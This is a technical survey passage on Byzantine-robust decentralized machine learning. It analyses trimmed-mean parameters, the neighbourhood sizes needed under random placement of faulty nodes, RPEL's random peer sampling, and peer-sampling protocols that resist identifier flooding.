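Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of *F*. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 photographs in ten classes were divided equally among 16 nodes. A server combined the nodes' models with the trimmed mean, for every *F* from 0 to 7. In some runs no node was Byzantine, and in others four nodes were and sent random vectors drawn from a normal distribution. They also varied how unevenly the classes were spread over the nodes. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for the most and least even splits.

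| *F* | No attackers, uneven data | No attackers, even data | Four attackers, uneven data | Four attackers, even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

When no attackers are present, guarding against seven lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points if the data is spread evenly across nodes and by 22 points if it is not. Guarding against four still lowers accuracy by 17 points on uneven data. The very small loss that Fang and colleagues found for the trimmed mean on handwritten digits therefore does not predict the loss in networks whose nodes hold different kinds of data.

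On uneven data with *F* = 4, accuracy is higher with four attackers than with none, probably because the attackers' random vectors often contain the most extreme values, which the rule discards first. The rule always removes eight of 16 values. Without attackers all eight are honest, but with four attackers perhaps only four are, so eight of the 12 honest values survive. If attackers sent moderate values instead, the rule would discard more honest ones, so the results under attack are probably optimistic.

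Setting *F* too low reduces accuracy far more than setting it too high. With four attackers and uneven data, *F* = 3 gives an accuracy close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, 43 points below the result for *F* = 4. Setting *F* to 5 lowers accuracy by less than 5 points. A designer who doubts the bound has good reason to round it up, but on uneven data each further increase also lowers accuracy.

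## Random placement and smaller neighbourhoods

Worst-case placement requires *F* = *b*. If positions are random, all *b* Byzantine nodes could still neighbour the same honest node, but this is extremely unlikely, so *F* can be far smaller.

### Counting Byzantine neighbours

Take any network in which every node has *m* neighbours, and let chance draw the *b* Byzantine nodes uniformly from all *n*. The neighbours of an honest node are *m* of the other *n* − 1 nodes, and *b* of those *n* − 1 are Byzantine. The number *X* of Byzantine neighbours therefore follows the hypergeometric distribution:

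$$P(X = k) = \binom{b}{k}\binom{n-1-b}{m-k}\Big/\binom{n-1}{m}.$$

The local guarantee fails if any honest node has more than *F* Byzantine neighbours. Two standard inequalities bound the chance of that, and El Mrini and colleagues use both for peers that nodes draw afresh in every round. The Chernoff bound covers one node:

$$P(X \ge k) \le e^{-m\,D(k/m\,\|\,b/(n-1))}, \qquad D(\alpha\|\beta) = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

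The quantity *D* is the relative entropy, which measures how far the observed share α lies from the expected share β. The union bound then adds the probabilities for all honest nodes. Neighbourhoods overlap, so the counts at different nodes are not independent, but the sum is still an upper bound. With confidence 1 − δ, no honest node has more than *F* Byzantine neighbours if

$$|H|\; e^{-m\,D((F+1)/m\,\|\,b/(n-1))} \le \delta.$$

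Suppose *n* = 1,000 and *b* = 100, and all 900 honest nodes must be safe with 99 per cent confidence. Under worst-case placement, the trimmed mean needs 2*b* + 1 = 201 neighbours. Under random placement, 21 neighbours with *F* = 10 are enough. A node is unsafe if 11 or more of its 21 neighbours are Byzantine, a share of at least 0.524 where the expected share is 0.1001. The relative entropy between these shares is 0.564, so the probability for one node is at most exp(−21 × 0.564) = 7.2 × 10⁻⁶. For all 900 nodes the bound is 0.0065, which is below 0.01. With 19 neighbours and *F* = 9 it is 0.018, so by this calculation 21 is the minimum.

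A node with 21 neighbours keeps only one of their values, as does a node with 201 neighbours under worst-case placement. The number of values kept rises quickly with more neighbours, because the Byzantine share of a larger neighbourhood varies less around 10 per cent. With 60 neighbours the bound gives *F* = 19 (the total is 0.0052), so the node cuts 38 values and keeps 22.

The Chernoff bound is also somewhat pessimistic. Summing the hypergeometric probabilities directly, still with the union bound, gives smaller values of *F*:

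| Neighbours | Byzantine on average | *F*, Chernoff | Values kept | *F*, exact tail | Values kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 19 | 22 | 17 | 26 |
| 201 | 20.1 | 43 | 115 | 37 | 127 |

With the exact tail, even 17 neighbours and *F* = 8 meet the 99 per cent target. The last row shows the benefit in a network that is dense anyway, where a node with 201 neighbours keeps one value under worst-case placement and more than a hundred under random placement.

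### How the neighbourhood grows

For the smallest neighbourhood, *F* is just under half of *m*, so the requirement is roughly

$$m \approx \frac{\ln(|H|/\delta)}{D(\tfrac12\,\|\,b/n)}, \qquad D(\tfrac12\,\|\,\beta) = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{4\beta(1-\beta)}.$$

The number of neighbours each node needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the network. If 10 per cent of nodes are Byzantine, the denominator is 0.51, and a network ten times as large needs between four and five more neighbours per node. The full bound, rounded up to an odd number, gives 21 neighbours for a thousand nodes, 25 for ten thousand, 31 for a hundred thousand and 35 for a million. The worst-case requirement for a million nodes is 200,001 neighbours per node.

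The Byzantine share matters much more. For 1,000 nodes and 99 per cent confidence, the Chernoff bound gives:

| Byzantine nodes | Worst case, 2*b* + 1 | Random placement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 7 |
| 50 | 101 | 13 |
| 100 | 201 | 21 |
| 200 | 401 | 49 |
| 300 | 601 | 125 |
| 400 | 801 | 535 |

As the share approaches one half, the relative entropy falls towards zero like 2(½ − *b*/*n*)², and most of the saving disappears.

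The logarithm comes from the requirement that *every* honest node be safe. If a tenth of all nodes are Byzantine and a designer accepts that, on average, 1 per cent of honest nodes have a Byzantine majority among their neighbours, seven neighbours per node are enough in a network of any size. *A Scalable Byzantine Grid* (2012) makes a similar concession for broadcasting a message, using at most four neighbours per node. If each node has the same probability of being Byzantine, the expected fraction of the grid that communicates reliably does not depend on the grid's size. The concession is more dangerous in optimisation, where an honest node that accepts false values passes the resulting errors on to its neighbours.

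### From safe neighbourhoods to agreement

The count does not depend on which nodes are linked, so it also holds for networks that cannot reach agreement. Suppose the 1,000 nodes are split into two groups of 500, and each node has 11 neighbours in its own group and 10 in the other, so that nearly half of all links cross between the groups. If one group holds 0, the other holds 1, and the Byzantine nodes send each neighbour the value that neighbour already holds, an honest node at 0 receives at most ten ones. It discards its ten highest values and stays at 0. The two groups therefore never agree, even though there is a 99 per cent probability that all 900 honest nodes have safe neighbourhoods.

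The theorem for trimming requires a (2*F* + 1)-robust network, which for *F* = 10 means 21-robust. No network in which every node has just 21 neighbours is 21-robust. In any two linked pairs with no node in common, each of the four nodes has one neighbour inside its own pair and so only 20 outside it, but 21-robustness requires at least one of them to have 21.

The known threshold for random networks does not close the gap, because Zhang and colleagues proved it for a constant *r* as *n* grows, whereas here *F*, and therefore *r*, must grow with ln *n*. If a designer uses the formula anyway, the required *r* rises with the number of neighbours. For *r* = 21 the formula gives an average of 46 neighbours, but with 46 neighbours the Chernoff bound gives *F* = 16, hence *r* = 33, for which the formula gives 69. *Robustness and Algebraic Connectivity of Random Interdependent Networks* (2015) covers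 growing *r*, with Erdős–Rényi networks as a special case. It shows that if links are likely enough, robustness grows in proportion to the average number of neighbours. A neighbourhood of order ln *n* is therefore plausible for small Byzantine shares, but without the constant of proportionality a designer cannot work out how many links to build.

Random regular networks, in which every node has the same number *m* of randomly chosen neighbours, allow an actual figure. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022), their algebraic connectivity is at least about *m* − 2√(*m* − 1), and a network whose algebraic connectivity exceeds *r* − 1 is at least ⌊*r*/2⌋-robust. To certify (2*F* + 1)-robustness this way, the designer needs

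$$m - 2\sqrt{m-1} > 4F + 1.$$

With 200 neighbours the Chernoff bound gives *F* = 42, the left side is 171.8 and the right side is 169, so the certificate narrowly holds. Under worst-case placement *F* is 100, and the same inequality needs 444 neighbours. Random placement therefore reduces the number of neighbours this method needs by a factor of about two, compared with nearly ten for the local count. The certificate is pessimistic, so between 21 and 200 neighbours is probably enough, but no theorem here establishes a figure below 200. For large *m* the inequality also requires *F* to be below a quarter of the neighbourhood, so the Byzantine share *b*/*n* must be below a quarter too, whereas the local count works for any share below a half.

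Clipping has the same gap, because the guarantee of CS+ depends on the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph as well as on *F*. Random placement helps here too. If no honest node has more than *F* Byzantine neighbours, removing the Byzantine nodes lowers the algebraic connectivity by at most *F*, so it is enough for the whole network's algebraic connectivity to exceed 5*F* instead of 5*b*. In random regular networks of 1,000 nodes, this condition requires about 375 neighbours per node, compared with about 550 in the worst case.

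Fang and colleagues' rule of thumb for Erdős–Rényi networks, that the smallest neighbourhood should exceed 2*b*, does not justify smaller neighbourhoods either. With 100 Byzantine nodes, it again requires more than 200 neighbours. The natural counterpart for random placement is a smallest neighbourhood above 2*F*, but they observed only that networks satisfying the 2*b* rule often meet the convergence condition.

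Some experiments avoid the difficulty through the way they build the network. El Mrini and colleagues point out that earlier tests of clipping rules generated the honest subgraph first and attached the Byzantine nodes afterwards. This ensures that the honest nodes are well connected to one another, which is not guaranteed when the network is built first and the Byzantine nodes are then chosen at random.

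### Networks in which the local count is enough

Some networks are laid out so regularly that safe neighbourhoods do imply that honest values reach every node. *Basil* (Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr, 2021) arranges the nodes in a one-way ring and trains the model in sequence. Each node stores the latest models from the *S* nodes before it, tests them on its own data, adopts the one with the lowest loss, updates it and sends it to the next *S* nodes. This rule needs only one honest model among the *S*, not a majority. Under worst-case placement *S* has to be *b* + 1, since all the Byzantine nodes may be consecutive.

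If the order on the ring is random, a smaller *S* is enough unless *S* Byzantine nodes happen to come in a row. There are *n* places where such a run can start, so the probability of failure is at most

$$n\cdot\frac{b}{n}\cdot\frac{b-1}{n-1}\cdots\frac{b-S+1}{n-S+1}.$$

For 33 Byzantine nodes among 100, the worst case needs *S* = 34. With a random order, Elkordy and colleagues calculate a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ for *S* = 10 and 4 × 10⁻⁷ for *S* = 15. In the 1,000-node example, the formula gives 0.9 per cent for *S* = 5, where the worst case needs 101. If a ring has no run of *S* consecutive Byzantine nodes, its honest nodes also stay connected, so the network doesn't have to meet any further condition. Using a smaller *S* does depend on the loss test, which assumes that all nodes have similar data. The proof that honest models always score better than Byzantine ones also assumes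 *S* = *b* + 1.

Bhandari and Vaidya (2007), in *Reliable Broadcast in Wireless Networks with Probabilistic Failures*, give a complete proof for nodes on a square grid that relay a single message. Each node fails independently with probability *p* and may then behave in the worst possible way, except that it cannot forge addresses or send different values to different neighbours. The proof runs as follows:

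1. Divide each node's neighbourhood of *m* nodes into overlapping quarters of *m*/4 nodes. There are 2*n* distinct quarters in the network.
2. If *m* is at least 8 ln *n* / *D*(½‖*p*), the Chernoff bound makes the probability that half of a given quarter is Byzantine at most 1/*n*². By the union bound, no quarter reaches half with probability at least 1 − 2/*n*.
3. A node accepts a value once more than half of one quarter has vouched for it. At least one of those neighbours is honest, so the value is correct.
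4. Every node just outside a region that already has the message has a complete quarter inside the region, so the message spreads one step at a time until it reaches the whole grid.

On a grid of 32 by 32 nodes with *p* = 0.1, the second step requires 109 neighbours, and the next available size on the grid is 120, more than five times the local count of 21. The relative entropy is the same as in the formula for *m* above. Bhandari and Vaidya prove that, up to a constant factor, the number of neighbours cannot grow more slowly if every honest node must receive the message, so the logarithm is unavoidable on these grids.

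A general network lacks the fourth step. Also, an honest node in relaying accepts one correct value and never changes it, while in optimisation the honest nodes' values differ from each other and change in every round.

### Nodes that change sides

In the models so far, a node is either Byzantine for the whole run or not at all. *Robust Distributed Optimization With Randomly Corrupted Gradients* (Turan, Uribe and colleagues, 2021) lets nodes change state during the run. In each round, a trustworthy node turns Byzantine with probability $p_b$, and a Byzantine node turns trustworthy with probability $p_t$. Each node therefore follows a two-state Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. In the long run, a node is Byzantine for a share $p_b/(p_b+p_t)$ of the time, which must be less than half. The number of Byzantine nodes in a single round has no limit, so they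 may occasionally be the majority.

Turan and colleagues assume a central server, so the position of a node is irrelevant, and they use each node's history. Their method, RANGE, works in three steps:

1. For each node, the server takes the gradients from the last *w* rounds. For each coordinate it finds the median and averages the values nearest to it, leaving out a share α₁ of the values.
2. It combines the resulting vectors from all nodes with the same rule, leaving out a share α₂.
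3. It divides the result by its length, so that only the direction remains, and takes a step of fixed size. A round in which both filters fail can therefore move the model by only one step.

Suppose there are 100 nodes, with $p_b$ = 0.02 and $p_t$ = 0.18. A trustworthy spell lasts 50 rounds on average and a Byzantine one between five and six, so each node is Byzantine a tenth of the time. A rule without memory that tolerates ten Byzantine nodes would meet more than ten in 42 per cent of rounds. RANGE with a window of 200 rounds and α₁ = 0.4 fails at a given node only if more than 80 of its last 200 gradients were false. Once the chain has settled, the probability of this is at most

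$$e^{-w\,(\alpha_1 - 0.1)^2\,(p_b+p_t)} = e^{-3.6} \approx 0.027.$$

The chance that more than ten of the 100 nodes fail in the same round is then about one in ten thousand.

A longer window reduces the failure probability, so α₂ can be very small. If a fixed share α of the nodes is Byzantine in every round, no algorithm can avoid an error proportional to α. In RANGE, α₂ replaces α, and Turan and colleagues conclude that this lower bound does not apply to nodes that switch between honest and Byzantine behaviour. While a node is honest, it gives the server information that a permanently Byzantine node would never provide.

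The gain depends on how quickly nodes switch between honest and Byzantine, and there is none if they never recover. If both switching probabilities are ten times smaller, the Byzantine share is still a tenth, but the window must be 2,000 rounds long for the same protection. The old gradients in the window also force the algorithm to take smaller steps.

The simple count of neighbours still works without any memory when nodes switch between honest and Byzantine, but it needs more neighbours. The number of Byzantine neighbours in each round still has a mean of a tenth of *m*. The union bound has to cover every round as well as every node, and it holds even though a node's states in successive rounds are related. For 1,000 nodes over 10,000 rounds, 39 neighbours with *F* = 19 are enough for 99 per cent confidence, compared with 21 neighbours for a fixed Byzantine set. As before, this limits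 the number of Byzantine nodes in each neighbourhood but does not by itself ensure agreement.

### When chance really picks the nodes

The calculations assume that the positions of the Byzantine nodes are independent of the links and that no one can change those positions in response to the links. Hardware faults that occur independently across machines satisfy both conditions. So does the attacker Bhandari and Vaidya consider, who remotely attacks every node and succeeds on each independently. Turan and colleagues describe a similar attacker who may target any node at any time. A firewall sometimes stops the attack, and the time until someone detects a successful one is also random.

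Another example is less convincing. A bilingual user helps to train an English text-completion model but types in another language after work, so their evening data are wrong for the task. Each user may well alternate in this way, but people in the same time zone finish work at about the same time, so their nodes turn Byzantine together. The calculation for RANGE assumes that nodes turn Byzantine independently.

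Shared software causes the same problem for placement. Suppose the 1,000 nodes belong to 100 organisations, each of which runs the same software on all ten of its machines, and a flaw makes every machine at ten organisations Byzantine. There are still 100 Byzantine nodes. If each node's 21 neighbours are all the machines of two other organisations and one machine of a third, more than ten of them are Byzantine whenever at least two of the three organisations are affected. On average, about 24 honest nodes will have more than ten Byzantine neighbours. With independent faults, the probability of even one such node was less than 1 per cent.

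A designer who knows which machines share software can choose neighbours to limit how many are Byzantine. If the 21 neighbours come from 21 different organisations, at most ten of them can be Byzantine, whichever ten organisations have the flaw. This bound on *F* is guaranteed, without any assumption about chance. But if all 1,000 machines run the same software, a single flaw can make most of them Byzantine at once, and no choice of neighbours helps.

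Designers can also create randomness by shuffling the nodes. In *Basil*, the nodes exchange identities, and then each computes the same random order from a shared seed, a number that starts the random generator. Elkordy and colleagues suggest using the number of nodes, for example. This seed is enough against accidental faults, but an attacker can compute the order in advance and take over machines that will be next to each other. The nodes should therefore draw an unpredictable seed after the attacker has committed to a set of machines. *Basil* also relies on the assumption that no node can create several identities, since otherwise an attacker could keep joining until it had the positions it wanted.

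The 21-neighbour design fails if the attacker picks targets after seeing the links. Eleven Byzantine neighbours are enough to control what an honest node accepts, so an attacker with 100 nodes can capture at least nine honest ones, and more if their neighbourhoods overlap. El Mrini and colleagues conclude that, for clipping rules on fixed networks, a small *F* is valid only if the attackers' positions are random, and that otherwise *F* has to go back up to *b*, which severely reduces performance.

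## Drawing random peers in every round

An algorithm can make a small *F* safe, even against an attacker who chooses the Byzantine nodes, by drawing the neighbourhoods at random. In Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL), by El Mrini and colleagues, every honest node contacts a new random set of *s* peers in each round. An attacker may still corrupt any *b* nodes, but no choice of nodes is better than another.

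### One round of the algorithm

In round *t*, each honest node *i* does the following:

1. It picks a few of its own training examples at random and computes the gradient $g_i(t)$ of its loss on them.
2. It updates its *momentum*, a running average of its gradients: $m_i(t) = \beta\, m_i(t-1) + (1-\beta)\, g_i(t)$.
3. It takes a step along the momentum instead of the gradient: $x_i(t+\tfrac12) = x_i(t) - \eta\, m_i(t)$.
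4. It draws *s* of the other *n* − 1 nodes uniformly at random and requests their parameters.
5. Honest peers reply with the result of their own step 3, and Byzantine peers reply with anything they like.
6. It combines the *s* replies and its own vector with a robust rule, and the result is $x_i(t+1)$.

A gradient computed from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the true gradient. The noise scatters the honest vectors, which makes false ones harder to detect. Momentum reduces the noise by averaging gradients over rounds. With β = 0.9, and if the true gradient changes little from round to round, the running average has about a nineteenth of the variance of a single gradient. El Mrini and colleagues credit momentum for a final error that does not depend on the noise. The guarantee in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), where a server contacts a random subset of nodes in each round,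 does depend on it.

### Why nodes request values

Earlier, de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite arrangement in *Epidemic Learning*, where each node *pushes* its parameters to *s* random others. Assuming that all nodes were honest, they found that choosing new random contacts each round speeds up training. When 96 nodes learned to classify colour photographs, training with new contacts reached 65.3 per cent accuracy after 3,000 rounds. A fixed random network reached 63.4 per cent, and an unlucky one, with two parts joined by only two links, reached 61.8 per cent.

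Pushing is unsafe with Byzantine nodes because they can send to every honest node in every round. If the 900 honest nodes in the 1,000-node example each pushed to 31 random peers, an honest node would receive about 28 honest vectors per round and as many as 100 false ones. De Vos and colleagues suggest that a busy node could ignore vectors after the first *k*, but with Byzantine nodes this makes things worse, since those that send early can fill all *k* places.

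When nodes request values from their peers, or *pull*, a Byzantine node can delay its reply and hold up any node that waits for all its peers. El Mrini and colleagues rule this out by assuming that honest nodes reply promptly, so a late reply identifies its sender as Byzantine. They leave open the case in which honest nodes may also be arbitrarily slow.

### The effective adversarial fraction

*F* again covers the largest number of Byzantine peers that any honest node draws in any round. Each node combines *s* + 1 vectors, including its own, so at most a share

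$$\frac{F}{s+1}$$

of them is false. El Mrini and colleagues call this the *effective adversarial fraction*. It must be below one half for any robust rule to work. It equals *b*/*n* if every node contacts all the others and is larger otherwise, because *F* has to cover the unluckiest draw.

The count of Byzantine neighbours under random placement carries over, except that the union bound has to cover all *T* rounds, as it did for nodes that change sides:

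$$T\,|H|\; e^{-s\,D((F+1)/s\,\|\,b/(n-1))} \le \delta.$$

For 1,000 nodes, 100 Byzantine nodes, 200 rounds and δ = 0.01, the smallest sample for a trimmed mean that needs 2*F* + 1 peers is 31, with *F* = 15. The left side is then 0.008, compared with 0.022 for 29 peers and *F* = 14. The fixed neighbourhoods needed 21 peers. The extra ten are due to the 200 rounds, since ln 200 divided by the relative entropy of 0.51 is about 10. Longer runs need only a few more peers, as the earlier figure of 39 for 10,000 rounds shows.

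With the same Chernoff bound, *F* and the fraction change as follows:

| Peers | *F*, fixed neighbours at random positions | *F*, 200 rounds of new draws | Effective adversarial fraction, new draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 12 | 0.55 |
| 31 | 13 | 15 | 0.47 |
| 60 | 19 | 22 | 0.36 |
| 201 | 43 | 48 | 0.24 |

Drawing new peers every round requires a slightly larger *F* than keeping fixed neighbours, but the guarantee holds for every set of 100 Byzantine nodes. The attacker may switch to a different set between rounds, provided it does so before the next draws. With 31 peers per node, the network transfers 31,000 vectors per round, compared with 999,000 if every node contacts every other.

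El Mrini and colleagues prove that a sample of order ln *n* is enough if the Byzantine share *b*/*n* stays constant. Their lemma asks for

$$s \;\ge\; \left\lceil \max\left\{\frac{1}{(\tfrac12 - b/n)^2},\; \frac{3}{b/n}\right\} \ln\frac{4T|H|}{\delta} \right\rceil + 2.$$

In the example this comes to 545 peers, because the lemma guarantees more than an honest majority. It keeps the effective adversarial fraction within a constant factor of *b*/*n*. With 545 peers the effective fraction is about 0.18.

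El Mrini and colleagues choose *s* and *F* for their experiments by simulation. They draw the number of Byzantine peers for every honest node and round, repeat this a few times, and take the largest number as *F*. They find that 30 peers keep an honest majority at every node for 200 rounds in a network of 100,000 nodes, 10,000 of them Byzantine. An exact calculation largely supports this. Each node has 31 vectors, so it loses its honest majority if at least 16 of its 30 peers are Byzantine, which has a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ per draw. With 90,000 honest nodes (the paper gives 80,000, which does not match a Byzantine share of 10 per cent), there are 18 million draws, and the expected number that lose the majority is about 0.07. Thirty peers are therefore enough in about 94 runs out of 100, and 34 peers in 99 out of 100. Five simulated runs, as in their test, cannot distinguish the two,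 since with 30 peers all five would keep an honest majority about 70 per cent of the time.

A single draw with too many Byzantine peers probably does limited harm. On a fixed network, a node with too many Byzantine neighbours has them in every round. In RPEL, the node draws new peers in the next round, and if its aggregation rule treats its own corrupted vector like any other input, it can discard that vector as an outlier.

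### Agreement without a connectivity condition

Safe neighbourhoods did not guarantee agreement on a fixed network, since two groups could stay apart for ever. Random draws remove this obstacle, because an honest node is as likely to draw from one group as from the other. El Mrini and colleagues can therefore replace the condition on the network with a condition on the rule, which they derive from two errors:

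- **Sampling.** A node sees at least *s* + 1 − *F* honest vectors, a random selection of all of them. The squared distance between the average of this selection and the average of all honest vectors is, on average, at most 1/(*s* + 1 − *F*) times the spread of the honest vectors.
- **Aggregation.** The rule misses the average of the selection by a squared distance of at most κ times the spread, where κ is the robustness coefficient from the discussion of accuracy.

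Both errors occur at each of two honest nodes, and bounding the squared difference between the nodes introduces a factor of 6. One round therefore multiplies the spread of the honest vectors by at most

$$6\left(\kappa + \frac{1}{s+1-F}\right).$$

The nodes are certain to approach one another if this factor is below 1. No rule can have a κ below *F*/(*s* + 1 − 2*F*), so the condition can hold only if *F*/(*s* + 1) is below one eighth, which is much stricter than requiring an honest majority. With 31 peers and *F* = 15, κ is at least 7.5 and the factor is at least 45, so the theorem does not guarantee that the 1,000 nodes agree.

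With a tenth of the nodes Byzantine, the effective adversarial fraction must lie between 0.1 and 0.125, which leaves little room for an unlucky sample. For the 1,000-node network, the Chernoff bound then gives no sample size smaller than the whole network. For 100,000 nodes it gives about 6,600 peers, and for a million about 7,300. The growth is still logarithmic, but the constant is more than a hundred times larger than for an honest majority. If only 1 per cent of 100,000 nodes are Byzantine, 110 peers with *F* = 13 are enough. All these figures assume a rule with the smallest possible κ, and known rules have larger coefficients.

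Where the condition holds and κ is of the order of *F*/(*s* + 1), the average squared gradient over *T* rounds at every honest node is, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draws, of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{F+1}{s+1}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{T}} \;+\; \frac{F+1}{s+1}\,G^2.$$

Here σ² bounds the noise in the gradients and *G*² is the heterogeneity. The first term disappears as training continues. The second is the error floor, which has the same form as the floor with a server, except that the effective adversarial fraction replaces *b*/*n*. Because the lemma keeps the two fractions within a constant factor, the floor matches the general lower bound in order of magnitude, but the factor can still matter. For 31 peers, (*F* + 1)/(*s* + 1) is 0.5, for 201 peers it is 0.24, and no sample can bring it below 0.1. Drawing few peers saves messages but probably reduces accuracy when the nodes' data differ.

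### Experiments

The experiments use a stronger adversary than many tests of robust rules. After an honest node draws its peers, any Byzantine peers see the honest vectors it has received, know its rule and compute a false vector for that node alone. They use three published attacks: *Sign flipping* reverses the direction of the honest updates, *Fall of Empires* pushes against the honest average, and *A Little Is Enough* adds a shift small enough to look like ordinary variation. Honest nodes defend with nearest neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean.

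| Task | *n* | *b* | *s* | *F* | Effective adversarial fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 10 | 15 | 7 | 0.44 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 30 | 6 | 15 | 6 | 0.375 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 20 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 20 | 3 | 19 | 3 | 0.15 |

On the digits, RPEL reaches very high accuracy against all three attacks in both networks. On the photographs, it comes close to 75 per cent with six peers, and contacting all 19 other nodes is no better, though it takes three times as many messages. The method still withstands the attacks when the data are more uneven. None of the four settings meets the condition for agreement, which requires a fraction below 0.125, so the experiments show that the method can work well where its theorem does not apply.

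Only the first row tests whether an *F* smaller than *b* is safe, because *F* equals *b* in the others. For 100 nodes and 15 peers, the chance that some honest node draws more than seven of the ten Byzantine nodes in any of 200 rounds is about 2.6 per cent. On the photographs with six peers, an honest node draws all three Byzantine nodes in 2 per cent of its rounds, which happens about 700 times across the network in 2,000 rounds. The runs with *F* equal to *b* show that fewer messages can be enough, but a worst-case design would use the same *F*.

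El Mrini and colleagues also compare RPEL with three rules for fixed networks: CS+, ClippedGossip with a computable threshold, and a trimming rule. To match RPEL's communication, they build a random connected network with *ns*/2 links, each carrying a vector in both directions every round. They place the Byzantine nodes at random and give the clipping rules the same *F* as RPEL. RPEL is clearly more robust, especially when *s* is small, and its advantage is most consistent for the honest node with the lowest accuracy.

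Some of this gap may come from how they built the fixed networks. They start from a random tree and add links at random, so some nodes have far fewer neighbours than average, while every node in RPEL has exactly *s* peers. A fixed network with *s* neighbours per node would be a closer match. *F* may also have been larger than the clipping rules needed, because a fixed network involves only one random placement, not 200 rounds of draws. El Mrini and colleagues add that fixed-network methods suit settings where most nodes cannot contact one another directly, and RPEL is not an option there.

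### Every node must be able to reach every other

RPEL reduces the number of messages but not the number of connections the network must support. With 31 peers per round, a node contacts on average all but two of the 999 others within 200 rounds. Robots with short-range radios cannot reach that many peers, nor can hospitals whose firewalls admit only a few partners.

De Vos and colleagues consider the requirement mild, since machines in a data centre can all reach one another and internet connections are generally good. They expect training to continue even if some pairs of nodes cannot communicate, as long as the network does not split. However, their nodes are all honest, and when some nodes are Byzantine, missing links can change the Byzantine share of a node's possible peers. If each honest node can reach only 499 others, including all 100 Byzantine nodes, that share is 20 per cent instead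 of 10, and 200 rounds require 73 peers instead of 31.

### Peer sampling under attack

The draw must also be uniform. If every node has a list of all members, as in a network run by one organisation, each can draw uniformly with its own random number generator. Nodes in very large networks with changing membership have no such list, so they use a *peer-sampling protocol*, in which each node keeps a short list of identifiers, its *view*, and refreshes it by exchanging identifiers with others. According to *SecureCyclon* (2023), this reliance on cooperation makes the protocols highly vulnerable to participants that want to bias the draw. If a Byzantine node floods the network with Byzantine identifiers, they appear in many views, and honest nodes contact Byzantine nodes more often than they would under a uniform draw.

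Brahms, a protocol from 2008, partly resists this. Each node has a set of slots, each with its own random hash function, which turns an identifier into a number. The slot keeps the identifier with the smallest number it has received. Repeating an identifier does not make its number smaller, so flooding has no effect on the slots, and over time they approach a uniform sample. However, the slots supply only part of the view. The rest comes directly from recent messages, so flooding still affects it. *AUPE* (Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère, 2026) reports that in simulations with 10,000 nodes, views under Brahms are 71 per cent Byzantine when 24 per cent of the nodes are, and no robust rule can work with peers drawn from such a view.

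AUPE counts how often each identifier has arrived and accepts frequent ones less readily. An identifier that has arrived ten times as often as the rarest one is a tenth as likely to be accepted. When 26 per cent of the nodes are Byzantine, their share of the views stays close to 26 per cent. A later paper, *Hopper* (Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Reveillere, 2026), describes an attack that gets around the counts. The Byzantine nodes behave well for 10,000 rounds and then flood the network with their identifiers. Suppose every identifier has arrived 10,000 times by then, and Byzantine ones now arrive ten times per round while honest ones arrive once. After 1,000 more rounds the counts are 20,000 and 11,000, a ratio of only 1.8, although Byzantine identifiers are arriving ten times as often. In the paper's simulation with 20 per cent Byzantine nodes, the Byzantine share of the views rose to about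 68 per cent and was still above 20 per cent after another 10,000 rounds. Hopper periodically reduces old counts so that recent behaviour weighs more, and it recovers faster.

For learning, the share of Byzantine peers has to be low in every round. Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRANITE* that earlier protocols only had to deliver messages eventually, so limiting the Byzantine share on average was enough. In a learning network, a brief surge of Byzantine peers can corrupt several models, which then spread from node to node.

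Their protocol stores every identifier that a node has received and chooses peers from this history with random hash functions, which it renews regularly. Flooding can at worst put all *b* Byzantine identifiers into the history at once. After that, every new identifier is honest, so the Byzantine share can only fall. If *C*(*t*) is the number of honest identifiers a node knows after *t* rounds, the share is at most *b*/(*b* + *C*(*t*)), and *C*(*t*) approaches |*H*| exponentially. With 300 nodes, 90 of them Byzantine, views of 20, and a starting list of 60 random identifiers, the bound starts at 68 per cent and falls to 43 per cent after 20 rounds and 31 per cent after 100. In effect, each node gradually compiles the membership list that RPEL assumes.

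Belal and colleagues trained classifiers on such a network with 20 peers per node, while the Byzantine nodes flooded the peer sampling and sent false models. With 30 per cent Byzantine nodes, the earlier protocol *BASALT* (2021) failed even when each node kept only one of its 20 received models. GRANITE came close to the accuracy reached without attackers, although in one setting it did so with a trimming rule but not with clipping. A plain coordinate-wise trimmed mean did not withstand the attacks.

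GRANITE also adjusts its filter to the estimated share of Byzantine nodes, but this probably contributed little when that share was 30 per cent. With the failure probability of 0.001 that Belal and colleagues use as an example, their formula gives a threshold of 19 out of 20 even after the estimate has fallen to its final value. The comparison with BASALT therefore mainly shows the value of GRANITE's peer selection.

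It does not show that 20 peers are safe in general. Even with uniform draws from this network, honest nodes would together receive a Byzantine majority roughly 300 times in 100 rounds. Belal and colleagues give no convergence theorem and assume the total number of Byzantine nodes is known.

*Fully-Distributed Construction of Byzantine-Resilient Dynamic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) proves that sampling can be almost uniform when honest nodes find peers by random walks, which pass a request from neighbour to neighbour. The method tolerates a number of Byzantine nodes that grows more slowly than *n* divided by a power of ln *n*, so it does not cover a constant share such as 10 per cent.

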